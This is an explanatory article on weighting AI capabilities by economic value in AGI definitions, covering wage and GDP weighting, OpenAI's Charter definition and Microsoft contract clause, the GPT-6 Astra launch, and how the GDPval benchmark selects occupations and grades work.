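# Weighting AI Capabilities by Economic Value in Definitions of AGI

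## How abilities can be weighted by economic value

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) dates from 1997 and roughly means an AI system that can do most of what people can do, at a human level or better. Its users mostly agree on this meaning but disagree about how to tell when someone has built such a system. Some definitions list mental abilities to be tested one by one. Others are based on economic value, the best known being OpenAI's, under which an AGI must outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Applying such a definition requires weighting each kind of work by its economic value, so that outperforming humans at some kinds counts for more than at others.

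The choice of weights matters mainly because AI has improved unevenly. If it had progressed evenly from mouse to chimp to human level, a scenario from an essay quoted in the LessWrong post *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a system would have met all the rival definitions of AGI at about the same time. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-5 on ten mental abilities and gave it full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The systems profiled in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) were strong in language and factual memory but weak in planning actions. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led the GDPx benchmark overall in late November 2026 but did badly at software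 engineering.

Whether a system with mixed results is "general" depends on how its wins and losses are combined. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the common claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The paper checked this claim against five families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance could certify it, and Aguilera Briones notes that these specify neither which tests to use nor how to combine the results.

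### Breadth, peak performance and the formula

Breadth is the number of domains, or the weighted share of them, that a system handles at human level. Peak performance, or depth, is how far it exceeds people in its strongest domains. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), uses the same two ideas to grade AI systems by level. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is at the top performance level because it outperforms the world's best scientists, but it does only one task. A "Competent AGI" must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. The paper doesn't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but below 100%.

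Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that DeepMind's paper allows only two degrees of breadth, "narrow" and "general". They proposed five, the fourth being mastery of a majority of human cognitive domains, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces their scheme. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues instead want the field to pursue depth. They argue that a system with limited energy will usually get further in a few tasks by concentrating on them than by spreading its energy over everything. They also argue that people are specialists, since even Magnus Carlsen is poor at chess by a computer's standard.

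The simplest rule for adding up the domains is a weighted count:

score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Each w is the weight of one domain, and the weights sum to 1. Each b is 1 if the system beats people in that domain and 0 otherwise. A system passes if its score is above one half, which is the plainest reading of "most".

Even before anyone picks weights, someone has to decide which people the machine must beat and what counts as a pass, because the b's depend on both. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) gave the model GLM 5.2 the 220 public tasks from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and compared its output with that of human experts. It won or tied about half as often against experts who had used AI as against experts working alone. A domain's b can therefore change from 1 to 0 with no change in the machine. The pass mark is also open to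 argument. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd takes OpenAI's wording to require that you would rather hire the AI for almost any job, which is much stricter than a pass mark of one half.

### Four kinds of weight

Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability an equal weight of 10% to favour breadth. Equal weights ignore differences in the size of domains, and the result depends on how finely the list divides them. For example, *How exposed is work to robotics? (2026)* adds up individual robot capabilities in its index, so an area of robotics split into four capabilities counts for more than an area with one. Removing everything under manipulation shifted the average occupation 11.6 percentile points in the ranking. When the researchers averaged within each area instead of summing, removing manipulation and removing locomotion had nearly equal effects, at 17.5 and 16.9 points.

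Headcount weighting gives each domain a weight equal to its share of workers. It leaves out pay, so a surgeon and a cashier count the same. A simple count of jobs also leaves out hours worked.

An occupation's wage-bill weight is its number of workers multiplied by their average pay. To weight individual tasks instead of whole occupations, researchers can use the task lists in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Wages leave out profits and any benefit of the work that nobody pays the worker for.

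GDP-share weights use value added, the part of a country's output that a sector produces, which includes profits as well as wages. This can produce strange results. Much of the value added in real estate, for example, is rent, which is a poor guide to how much human ability the sector uses. GDP figures also come by sector, so each sector's share has to be divided among its occupations. Zeinali and colleagues divide it by employment. Healthcare practitioners, business and finance staff, and sales staff each number about four million people, but they receive 6.1%, 12.4% and 20.2% of the total weight, respectively. Part of that difference reflects which occupations *GDPval* included in each sector, so the weights shouldn't be taken to represent the whole economy.

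Wages and GDP leave out unpaid work, so they include childcare by a nanny but not the same care by a parent. Morris and colleagues raise a related worry about abilities such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which these measures capture only indirectly, such as through a book's sales or a chief executive's success.

For now, weighting work by wages or by GDP gives broadly similar results, but the two could diverge. In a model by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. Weights based on wages would then reflect almost none of total output. Togelius (2024) pointed out in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* that work becomes less valuable when machines take it over, so the weights may also shift as soon as AI does well on the weighted tasks.

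### An economy of 100 workers

Take a made-up economy with five kinds of work.

| Domain | Workers | Average pay | Wage bill | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 40 | $60,000 | $2,400,000 | 37.4% |
| Care and trades | 45 | $45,000 | $2,025,000 | 31.5% |
| Management | 10 | $130,000 | $1,300,000 | 20.2% |
| Science | 4 | $100,000 | $400,000 | 6.2% |
| AI research | 1 | $300,000 | $300,000 | 4.7% |
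| Total | 100 | | $6,425,000 | 100% |

Suppose a broad system outperforms people only in office work and management, two of the five domains, which together account for 50% of workers and 57.6% of wages. A deep system outperforms people only in science and AI research, also two of the five domains, which account for 5% of workers and 10.9% of wages. If an AGI must outperform people in a majority of the weighted total, the broad system qualifies when domains are weighted by wages but not when they are weighted by headcount, where it reaches exactly half. With equal weights, both systems score 40% and neither qualifies.

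Weighting by GDP also requires an assumption about profits. Suppose the laboratory that employs the AI researcher makes a $1 million annual profit and every other employer breaks even. Total value added rises to $7,425,000. The laboratory's profit lowers the broad system's score to 49.8%, so it now fails. The deep system's score rises to 22.9%, which is still far from passing.

The choice of domains can change the result more than the choice of weights. If the four scientists are split into four fields of one person each, there are eight domains and the deep system wins five, so under equal weights it becomes the one that passes. The results under headcount and wage weights stay the same, because the four new weights add up to the old one. But those results depend on which work is counted in the total. Care and the trades involve physical work, which many definitions exclude; *GDPval* included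 only occupations it judged predominantly digital. Excluding those 45 workers raises the broad system's share from 57.6% to 84.1% of wages and from 50% to 90.9% of headcount, though its abilities are unchanged.

The tie at 2 out of 5 illustrates a wider problem with totals. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) warns that an aggregate can make quite different situations look identical, so people who use the number later can't recover the difference they need. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a profile instead of a total. It compares a system with a sample of adults on each of ten mental faculties, partly because a serious weakness in one faculty is likely to block some real tasks however good the others are. A profile is reasonable for diagnosis but less helpful to somebody who needs a yes-or-no answer.

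Changing the type of average is an intermediate option. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports the arithmetic mean, as a measure of breadth, alongside the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. With the geometric mean, strength in one domain compensates less for weakness in another. A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another has an arithmetic mean of 50 but a geometric mean of 30, and a single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

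### Counting wins and measuring value

All the counting rules so far ignore how much better a system is than people. If the deep system does research 10% better than the five researchers, it scores 10.9% of wages, and it gets the same score if it does a thousand times as much research as they do. A system can raise a pass-or-fail score only by winning another domain, so the rule favours breadth whatever the weights. High weights on research would raise the deep system's score, but by the same amount for a narrow win as for a huge one.

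A measure of total value produced works differently. Let each domain's wage bill stand for the value its workers produce, and multiply it by how many times their output the system manages:

value = v₁m₁ + v₂m₂ + … + vₙmₙ

Here v is the value of the human work in a domain and m is the system's output as a multiple of it. If we count only the domains where each system outperforms people, and suppose the broad system produces 1.1 times what the office workers and managers do, its output is worth $4.07 million. The researchers' work is worth only $700,000, but at ten times their output the deep system produces $7 million. It overtakes the broad system at a little under six times their output. This assumes that additional research sells for the same price as the first unit. If the price falls as output grows, the deep system needs a higher multiple to overtake the broad one, and it may never do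 so.

Most real benchmarks fall between the two. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) replaces the 1 or 0 with a model's accuracy and multiplies it by each sector's share of US GDP, which gives partial credit for being partly right but still stops at 100%. Qwen3-235B "covered" $7.6 trillion of GDP with 84.5% accuracy on one test, but $9.3 trillion with only 59.2% accuracy on another. The dollar figure evidently depends heavily on which sectors a test's questions cover.

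Zeinali and colleagues measure economic value more directly. They value each task at the hours the expert spent on it times the median wage in that occupation. The model is credited with the full amount for a win or a tie and nothing for a loss, minus the cost of running it. By this measure, a model can win or tie more often in one field than in another but produce less value there. In personal care and service, which here means work like drawing up travel itineraries, GLM 5.2 won or tied 95.8% of the time and produced $53.92 a task. In architecture and engineering, it won or tied 69.0% of the time and produced $204.84 a task. Each figure is based on ten tasks, and the judge was another AI model, which agreed with human experts in 23 of the 32 comparisons they checked. But the 95% intervals around the two dollar figures don't overlap, so the reversal is probably not just noise.

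If a dollar figure is based on the hours of expert work a machine replaces, an engineering drawing twice as good as the expert's counts the same as one that only matches it. The figure increases with success at expensive work, but not with depth of ability. Accounting for depth would require pricing what the machine made instead of the hours it replaced.

### Four views on the weights

One view is that wages and GDP are the right weights, or at least the best available, because they track how much of people's work a system can do. *GDPval* follows this view by selecting large sectors and, within them, the occupations with the biggest payrolls. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call this weighting a mistake. They test only the domains where they expect customers to pay most for the strongest models, which leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Hendrycks and colleagues keep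 money out of the definition because they are measuring a mind rather than an economy. The remaining view weights abilities by their consequences. It gives the most weight to AI research, which could speed up every other ability, and to help with biological weapons or hacking, two of the severe risks listed in *AGI*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

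## OpenAI's definition of AGI and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter, a short set of principles published in April 2018. The definition is an aside in the mission statement, which says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI, meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. The Charter doesn't list that work, set a test or say who decides whether a system qualifies. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the wording unchanged since at least March 2019, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) still quoted it in late October.

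Journalists often paraphrase the definition, and small changes in wording change which systems qualify. Fortune (2025) gave it as most economically valuable "cognitive tasks", which leaves out physical work. A later article in the same magazine, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), gave it as all economically valuable work. A system that beat people at every office job but could do nothing physical would be AGI under the first version but not the second. Both versions also require a machine only to match humans, whereas the Charter requires it to outperform them.

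### What each phrase leaves open

**"Highly autonomous systems."** The Charter does not specify how long a system must work without help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while an employee may work on a project for months. A manager who has to set every task and check every result is still doing part of the work.

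It is also unclear what counts as part of the system. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract environments that a player must work out without instructions. EconoTimes reported that Astra scored 62.7% on it with the organisers' standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with a harness that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. Someone applying the Charter has to decide which combination of model and harness is the system. The plural "systems" might even allow specialised programs to qualify together when none is general.

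The Charter says AGI must "outperform humans" but doesn't say which humans. For surgery, the median adult would be a very low standard and the best surgeon a very high one. The most practical comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the job, but that person may now be using AI too, and Zeinali and colleagues found that this makes the standard much harder to meet. The Charter also doesn't mention cost. A system that drafts better contracts than a lawyer would outperform the lawyer in quality, but few clients would use it if it cost ten times as much.

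**"Most"** could refer to tasks, hours, jobs or dollars. Suppose every job in an economy consists of ten tasks. Eight are routine and together take 16 hours of a 40-hour week, and the other two take the remaining 24. A system that beats people only at the eight routine tasks in every job is AGI if "most" refers to tasks, because it outperforms people at 80% of them. It isn't AGI if "most" refers to hours, because those tasks fill only 40% of working time. Counting dollars also gives 40% if each hour earns the same pay, and counting jobs gives zero because the system couldn't take over any job completely. All of these are reasonable ways to read "most work". An employer deciding how many people to keep would probably care about the hours, and a worker worried about being replaced would care about the whole job.

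The Charter does not exclude physical work from **"economically valuable work"**, although *GDPval* largely does. In the economy of 100 workers, whether physical work counts could by itself decide whether the broad system passed. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the phrase also contains a value judgement, because what counts as valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Two countries could therefore disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

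### Survey definitions and the $100 billion test

Researchers who survey AI experts need a more precise definition than the Charter's, because forecasts are hard to interpret if each respondent has a different event in mind. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This definition specifies two things the Charter leaves open, the unit of work (a profession) and the standard of comparison (a typical human), but it still leaves out cost.

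Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used the same term for a much higher standard, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers told respondents to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to consider whether the machines were feasible rather than whether anyone had adopted them. They also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

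Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should arrive at about the same time. But the 2,778 researchers who answered the survey in late 2023 gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. Both forecasts predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and the gap may partly reflect differences in how the questions were worded. Still, the forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same thing differed by 69 years, and these descriptions were far more careful than the Charter's.

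The other well-known attempt to define AGI precisely used profit. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Accounts differ on how this related to the Charter definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* described the profits as a condition in addition to outperforming humans. A later article in The Decoder, also drawing on The Information, described a separate category called "Sufficient AGI", which the companies added in 2023.

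The figure came from the investors' contracts, not from any measure of what machines could do. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, and the test was whether its AI could generate enough to pay them the maximum. Microsoft's share was $92 billion, which also appears in its planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The amount had risen by June 2025, The Decoder reported, so the standard for AGI had become harder to meet for reasons unrelated to AI.

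Profit measures success in a market, so it is a poor guide to the breadth of an AI's abilities. Suppose one company's AI only designs drugs and earns $10 billion a year, making $100 billion in ten years from one narrow skill. Suppose another company's AI does almost all office work better than people, but five rivals sell equally good systems. Competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them, so the company may earn almost nothing, although its customers gain enormously. The first company would pass a profit test that the second would fail. In terms of the two formulas in the previous section, the Charter's definition counts the work at which a system outperforms people, while a profit test uses a sum of money, and the seller's share of that sum depends on competition as well as ability.

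The contract was closer to a test of ability than its reputation suggests, because OpenAI didn't have to earn the profits, only to have AI capable of generating them. But judging that capability requires forecasting prices, demand and costs, and the forecast could be as disputed as the word "most" in OpenAI's definition of AGI.

### A contract that depended on AGI

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing $1 billion. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that the 36-page contract defines AGI in the Charter's words, changed only from plural to singular. OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to the technology if it determined that the company had achieved AGI. According to The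 Decoder, this was meant to prevent a single profit-driven company from controlling something that might change the world.

This arrangement let OpenAI decide whether a very loose definition of AGI applied, even though OpenAI stood to gain from deciding that it did. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The "sufficient AGI" standard gave Microsoft some protection, since its exclusive rights would end only if the board based its finding on a method Microsoft had approved.

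The dispute became serious in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its for-profit arm and Microsoft wanted the clause removed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that AGI was in sight. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed this as hype and proposed 10% annual growth in global GDP as his own test. Nadella's test would be hard to manipulate, but it measures how widely people have adopted AI and how the rest of the economy responds, so a machine that met every survey definition would still fail it if nobody used the machine.

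In October 2025, the companies settled on new terms, which OpenAI (2025) published in a joint statement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. The new terms didn't make the definition of AGI any clearer, since the statement gave no criteria for the panel to apply. It also didn't name the panel's members.

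The panel mattered for only six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged, but on 27 April they amended the agreement again. According to a statement both companies posted (OpenAI, 2026), the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. GeekWire noted that The Information had put the cap at $38 billion. The statement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and OpenAI's president later confirmed that no contractual trigger remained.

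When the $100 billion story appeared, Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* asked why the companies hadn't simply tied their deal to profits and left AGI out. The final version of the deal is close to that, since it replaces the definition with a date and a dollar limit. This is fairly good evidence that the Charter's wording was unsuitable for a contract, but it isn't conclusive, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI, for instance, gained the freedom to sell all its products through other cloud providers.

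Musk's lawsuit didn't force anyone to interpret the definition, even though he accused OpenAI of betraying a mission that refers to AGI. According to Rocket Drew's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* (The Information, 2026), the judge told jurors that this wasn't a technical case and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

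On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, for the news site Axios, Fried (2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and thought people might later date its arrival to about this model, but that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Forlini reported Brockman's view that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once predicted.

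When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). A year earlier, a formal declaration could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology, but by September it would have had no effect on the contract. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, counted 129 days between the amended deal and the briefing, but said that the sequence of dates can't prove a motive.

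Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, set Brockman's remark beside the Charter definition. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test; and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which is closer to ordinary office work. These results are impressive, but they don't show whether Astra meets the definition, because none of them estimates the share of paid work at which it beats people. OpenAI published no *GDPval* score with Astra, and Tech Trenches found none in the system card, the technical report that accompanied the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* called the score "the missing number". A high score wouldn't have proved that Astra meets the definition, since *GDPval* tests separate digital tasks and not whole jobs, but it would have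 been more relevant than a mathematics score.

Some of the criticism applies to a different definition of AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that Astra would surely fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Such failures would count against a claim that Astra matches every human mental ability, but they matter much less under the Charter, because a system could fail at a child's puzzle and still outperform adults at most of the work they are paid for.

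### Whether the definition needs to be checkable

Brockman's phrase "mission concept" suggests the best defence of the Charter's wording. A mission statement has to indicate what an organisation is working towards, and OpenAI wrote this one when nobody knew what form advanced AI would take. A list of tests chosen in 2018 would probably have become obsolete within a few years. The Charter's loose wording at least directs attention to AI's effect on human work, and it is clear in extreme cases. On any reading, the chatbots of 2018 were not AGI, and machines that did every job better and more cheaply would be. On this view, the argument over Astra is to be expected while AI is between those extremes. Altman has said that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp" than about whether they have reached AGI.

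The objection is that a claim nobody can check is useful mainly for publicity. Johnson doesn't think Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition or measurement to judge it by. Altman has come close to agreeing. He has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", and said on a podcast quoted by Windows Central that "we never defined that". Tech Trenches disagrees about the Charter, arguing that its definition could be checked because it "pointed at payroll". But the definition can be checked only after someone has chosen the comparison group, the cost limit and the unit of work, and has decided whether physical work counts. OpenAI could publish those choices without changing the Charter.

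The defence also doesn't cover OpenAI's promise in the Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project with compatible values if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to recognise when a competitor was about two years from AGI, and it could nearly always interpret the present wording to mean that the competitor wasn't close enough.

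## The case for weighting by wages and GDP

The Charter doesn't say which work is economically valuable, and people who favour wage and GDP weights would let the market decide. An employer who pays an accountant $80,000 a year presumably expects the work to be worth at least that much. An occupation's wage bill adds up many such judgements by people with money at stake. Pay also provides a common unit, without which there is no obvious way to weigh a legal brief against an engineering drawing.

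The data are public, too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and pay for about 830 occupations, O*NET lists the tasks in each, and the government publishes GDP by industry. Anyone can recompute the weights and check whether a test's designer followed them. Wages are an imperfect guide to how useful a skill is because they also depend on how scarce it is, but the case for using them only requires that they be a better guide than the designer's preferences.

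### What designers test without weights

Those preferences have been fairly lopsided. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks to O*NET's occupations. Most of the effort had gone into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US jobs. They estimate that management work is 88% digital and legal work 70%, so AI agents could in principle attempt most of both. Yet management supplied only 1.4% of the examples, and legal work 0.3%.

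Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to convenience. Benchmark designers favour work with clear instructions and easily checked answers. That kind of work is also the easiest to train models on, so an average over existing benchmarks would probably overstate AI's capabilities. Some emphasis on programming is reasonable because software helps with many other jobs, but a programming test is weak evidence of whether a system can run a department.

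Building a test from what people already ask AI to do has a similar problem. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, searched 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for examples of the 2,087 work activities in O*NET. They found at least 50 usable examples for only 143 activities, or 6.9%. They estimate that a search costing about 300 times as much would have raised this to 38.6%. Few people use chatbots for the remaining activities, in some cases perhaps because chatbots are bad at them.

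Starting from wages and GDP seems to produce a broader test. The 220 public tasks in *GDPval* touched 47.8% of the broad kinds of work that Wang and colleagues distinguished, and none of the other 42 benchmarks touched more. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test with 2,294 tasks, touched 13.0%.

### How GDPval chooses occupations

In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each produced more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional and technical services, health care, finance, retail, wholesale and information. It then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation. This had some odd results. Pharmacists and private detectives represent retail, for example, and customer service representatives represent finance.

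Next, OpenAI removed occupations that were not mainly digital. It used its GPT-4o model to label each O*NET task in an occupation as digital or not. It also scored each task by dividing the task's O*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance by their maximums and averaging the results. For example, a task rated 7 out of 7 for frequency, 4 out of 5 for importance and 90 out of 100 for relevance scores (1 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.9. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total score.

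Suppose a job consists of that task and two others, which score 0.6 and 0.5. If the tasks scoring 0.9 and 0.5 are digital, the digital share is 1.4 out of 2.0, or 70%, and the job qualifies. If only the task scoring 0.9 is digital, the share is 45% and the job doesn't qualify. The calculation accounts for how often people do a task but not how long it takes, which may be why registered nurses qualified as mainly digital workers.

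From the remaining occupations, OpenAI took the five with the highest total wages in each sector, except in retail, which has four. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year, equal to about a tenth of US GDP.

The procedure limits the designer's freedom, but OpenAI still chose the 5% and 60% thresholds and the number of occupations per sector. Real estate is above the 5% threshold, so the list includes concierges and rental clerks. Education isn't one of the nine sectors, so the list leaves out teachers, however large their wage bill. Kan and colleagues also object that customers would pay little for better AI in some of the included sectors. But OpenAI published its rules, so a critic can change a threshold and see which occupations enter or leave. That is much harder to do with a test whose designer picked tasks because they were interesting.

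The 44 occupations are also less than 5% of the 1,016 in O*NET. Wan and colleagues tried to cover all of them with EconEvals, which uses language models to write the test questions. They estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for those in *GDPval*. For the occupations that both tests cover, their rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. EconEvals is therefore a useful but imperfect substitute, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks in *GDPval* are of higher quality. EconEvals also compares each model's answers with those of an older model, o3-mini, rather than with a professional's work, so it can show that one model is better than another across the economy, but not that either outperforms people.

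Both tests describe the American economy. Nursing would have a lower wage weight in a country that paid nurses less for the same work, and a country with large farming and mining sectors would have a different list of sectors. This is a weakness in a definition of AGI that refers to humans in general, but it is fairly easy to reduce because many countries publish figures for pay and output. Replacing the tasks would take more work, since O*NET describes jobs as Americans do them and the experts drew on their own careers.

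### From occupations to tasks

OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. These professionals turned their own work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. Other experts checked that each task was realistic and that someone else in the occupation could complete it. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation, 1,320 in all, and OpenAI has released five per occupation.

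*GDPval* reports in its main text that the average task takes an expert about seven hours. An appendix table gives an average of 8.6 hours for the full set, but a few very long tasks, including one of 605 hours, raise that figure. The median is four hours.

OpenAI gave each task a dollar value based on hours and median wages, a method that Zeinali and colleagues later adopted. Values in the full set range from $8.53 to about $32,000, with a median of $147 and an average of $391. These values are probably too low for the experts who did the work, because they were more experienced than the typical worker. When Zeinali and colleagues used mean instead of median wages, the value of GLM 5.2's output rose from $74.19 to $85.57 a task.

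A common criticism is that the tasks are too neatly specified. The model receives one request with all the necessary files and produces one answer. It can't ask questions or get a client's comments on a first draft. The experts rated 89% of the tasks about as clear as real ones, but OpenAI concedes that people in real jobs often have to work out what the task is before starting it.

OpenAI tested the effect of giving less context by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on them, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that a test of carefully chosen occupations can still sample the easier part of the work in each.

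OpenAI also left out tasks that require proprietary software, private personal information or communication with other people. These omissions matter because Wan and colleagues found that privacy rules and proprietary systems were the main obstacles to saving workers' time, apart from limits inherent in chatbots. A lawyer's pay covers meeting the client as well as writing the brief. If a test includes lawyers because of their total wages but covers only brief-writing, its results overstate how much of the job AI has been shown to do.

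### How experts grade the work

Graders from the same occupation see the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and rank them. A comparison takes over an hour on average. For the published results, each model attempted every public task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for nine comparisons per task for each model. The main score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The blinding wasn't perfect, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself.

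Graders disagreed quite often. OpenAI scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores. By this measure, human experts agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% for two graders who picked winners by tossing a coin. When OpenAI asked other experts to look again at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored the model's work.

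Averaging hundreds of comparisons removes much of this noise, but not the tastes that graders share. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. If most graders slightly overrate attractive documents, more comparisons won't correct for it.

OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five points below the rate at which experts agreed with each other. It costs far less than expert grading but was less reliable on work by OpenAI's strongest models, and OpenAI doesn't treat it as a replacement for experts.

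### Applying GDP weights to the scores

The benchmark uses wages and GDP to choose which occupations to include, but each occupation then has the same number of tasks, so neither affects how much an occupation contributes to the score. The five arts and media occupations on the list, which include film editors and journalists, have about 380,000 workers in total and make up 11.4% of the score, while the 1.65 million software developers make up 2.3%.

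Zeinali and colleagues corrected for this in October 2026 by dividing each sector's share of the nine sectors' combined GDP among its tested occupations, in proportion to employment:

occupation's weight = sector's share of GDP × occupation's share of the sector's tested workers

If a sector produces 10% of the total and half of its tested workers are nurses, nurses receive a weight of 5%. The researchers decided against wage bills because their main measure already values each task at the expert's hourly wage, so weighting by wages as well would have counted pay twice.

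The table shows results for six of their 13 categories. The last two columns give the share of tasks on which GLM 5.2 won or tied.

| Kind of work (occupations tested) | Workers, millions | Share of score, equal weights | Share of score, GDP weights | GLM 5.2, equal weights | GLM 5.2, GDP weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management (7) | 6.77 | 15.9% | 19.7% | 77.1% | 78.7% |
| Sales (8) | 4.00 | 18.2% | 20.2% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
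| Office support (5) | 5.99 | 11.4% | 13.9% | 36.0% | 38.1% |
| Arts and media (5) | 0.38 | 11.4% | 7.1% | 52.0% | 46.1% |
| Healthcare practitioners (3) | 3.92 | 6.8% | 6.1% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Software development (1) | 1.65 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The largest change is in healthcare. GLM 5.2 won or tied on 80% of tasks for nurse practitioners, 60% for pharmacists and 20% for registered nurses. Registered nurses are by far the largest group, so the weighted result is close to theirs. However, each occupation has only five public tasks, so one different verdict would move the figure for registered nurses to 40% or zero.

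Over all 44 occupations, the weights made almost no difference. GLM 5.2 won or tied on 58.2% of tasks when every task counted equally and on 58.0% under the GDP weights. It was good at some heavily weighted work, such as management, and bad at other heavily weighted work, such as office support, so the effects cancelled out. The weights could matter more for a system with more concentrated strengths. For this model, the choice of weights mattered far less than the choice of opponent, since it won or tied only about half as often against experts who had used AI.

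Even with GDP weights, arts and media count for more than healthcare practitioners, although they have only about a tenth as many workers. This is because the information sector's share of GDP is divided among relatively few people.

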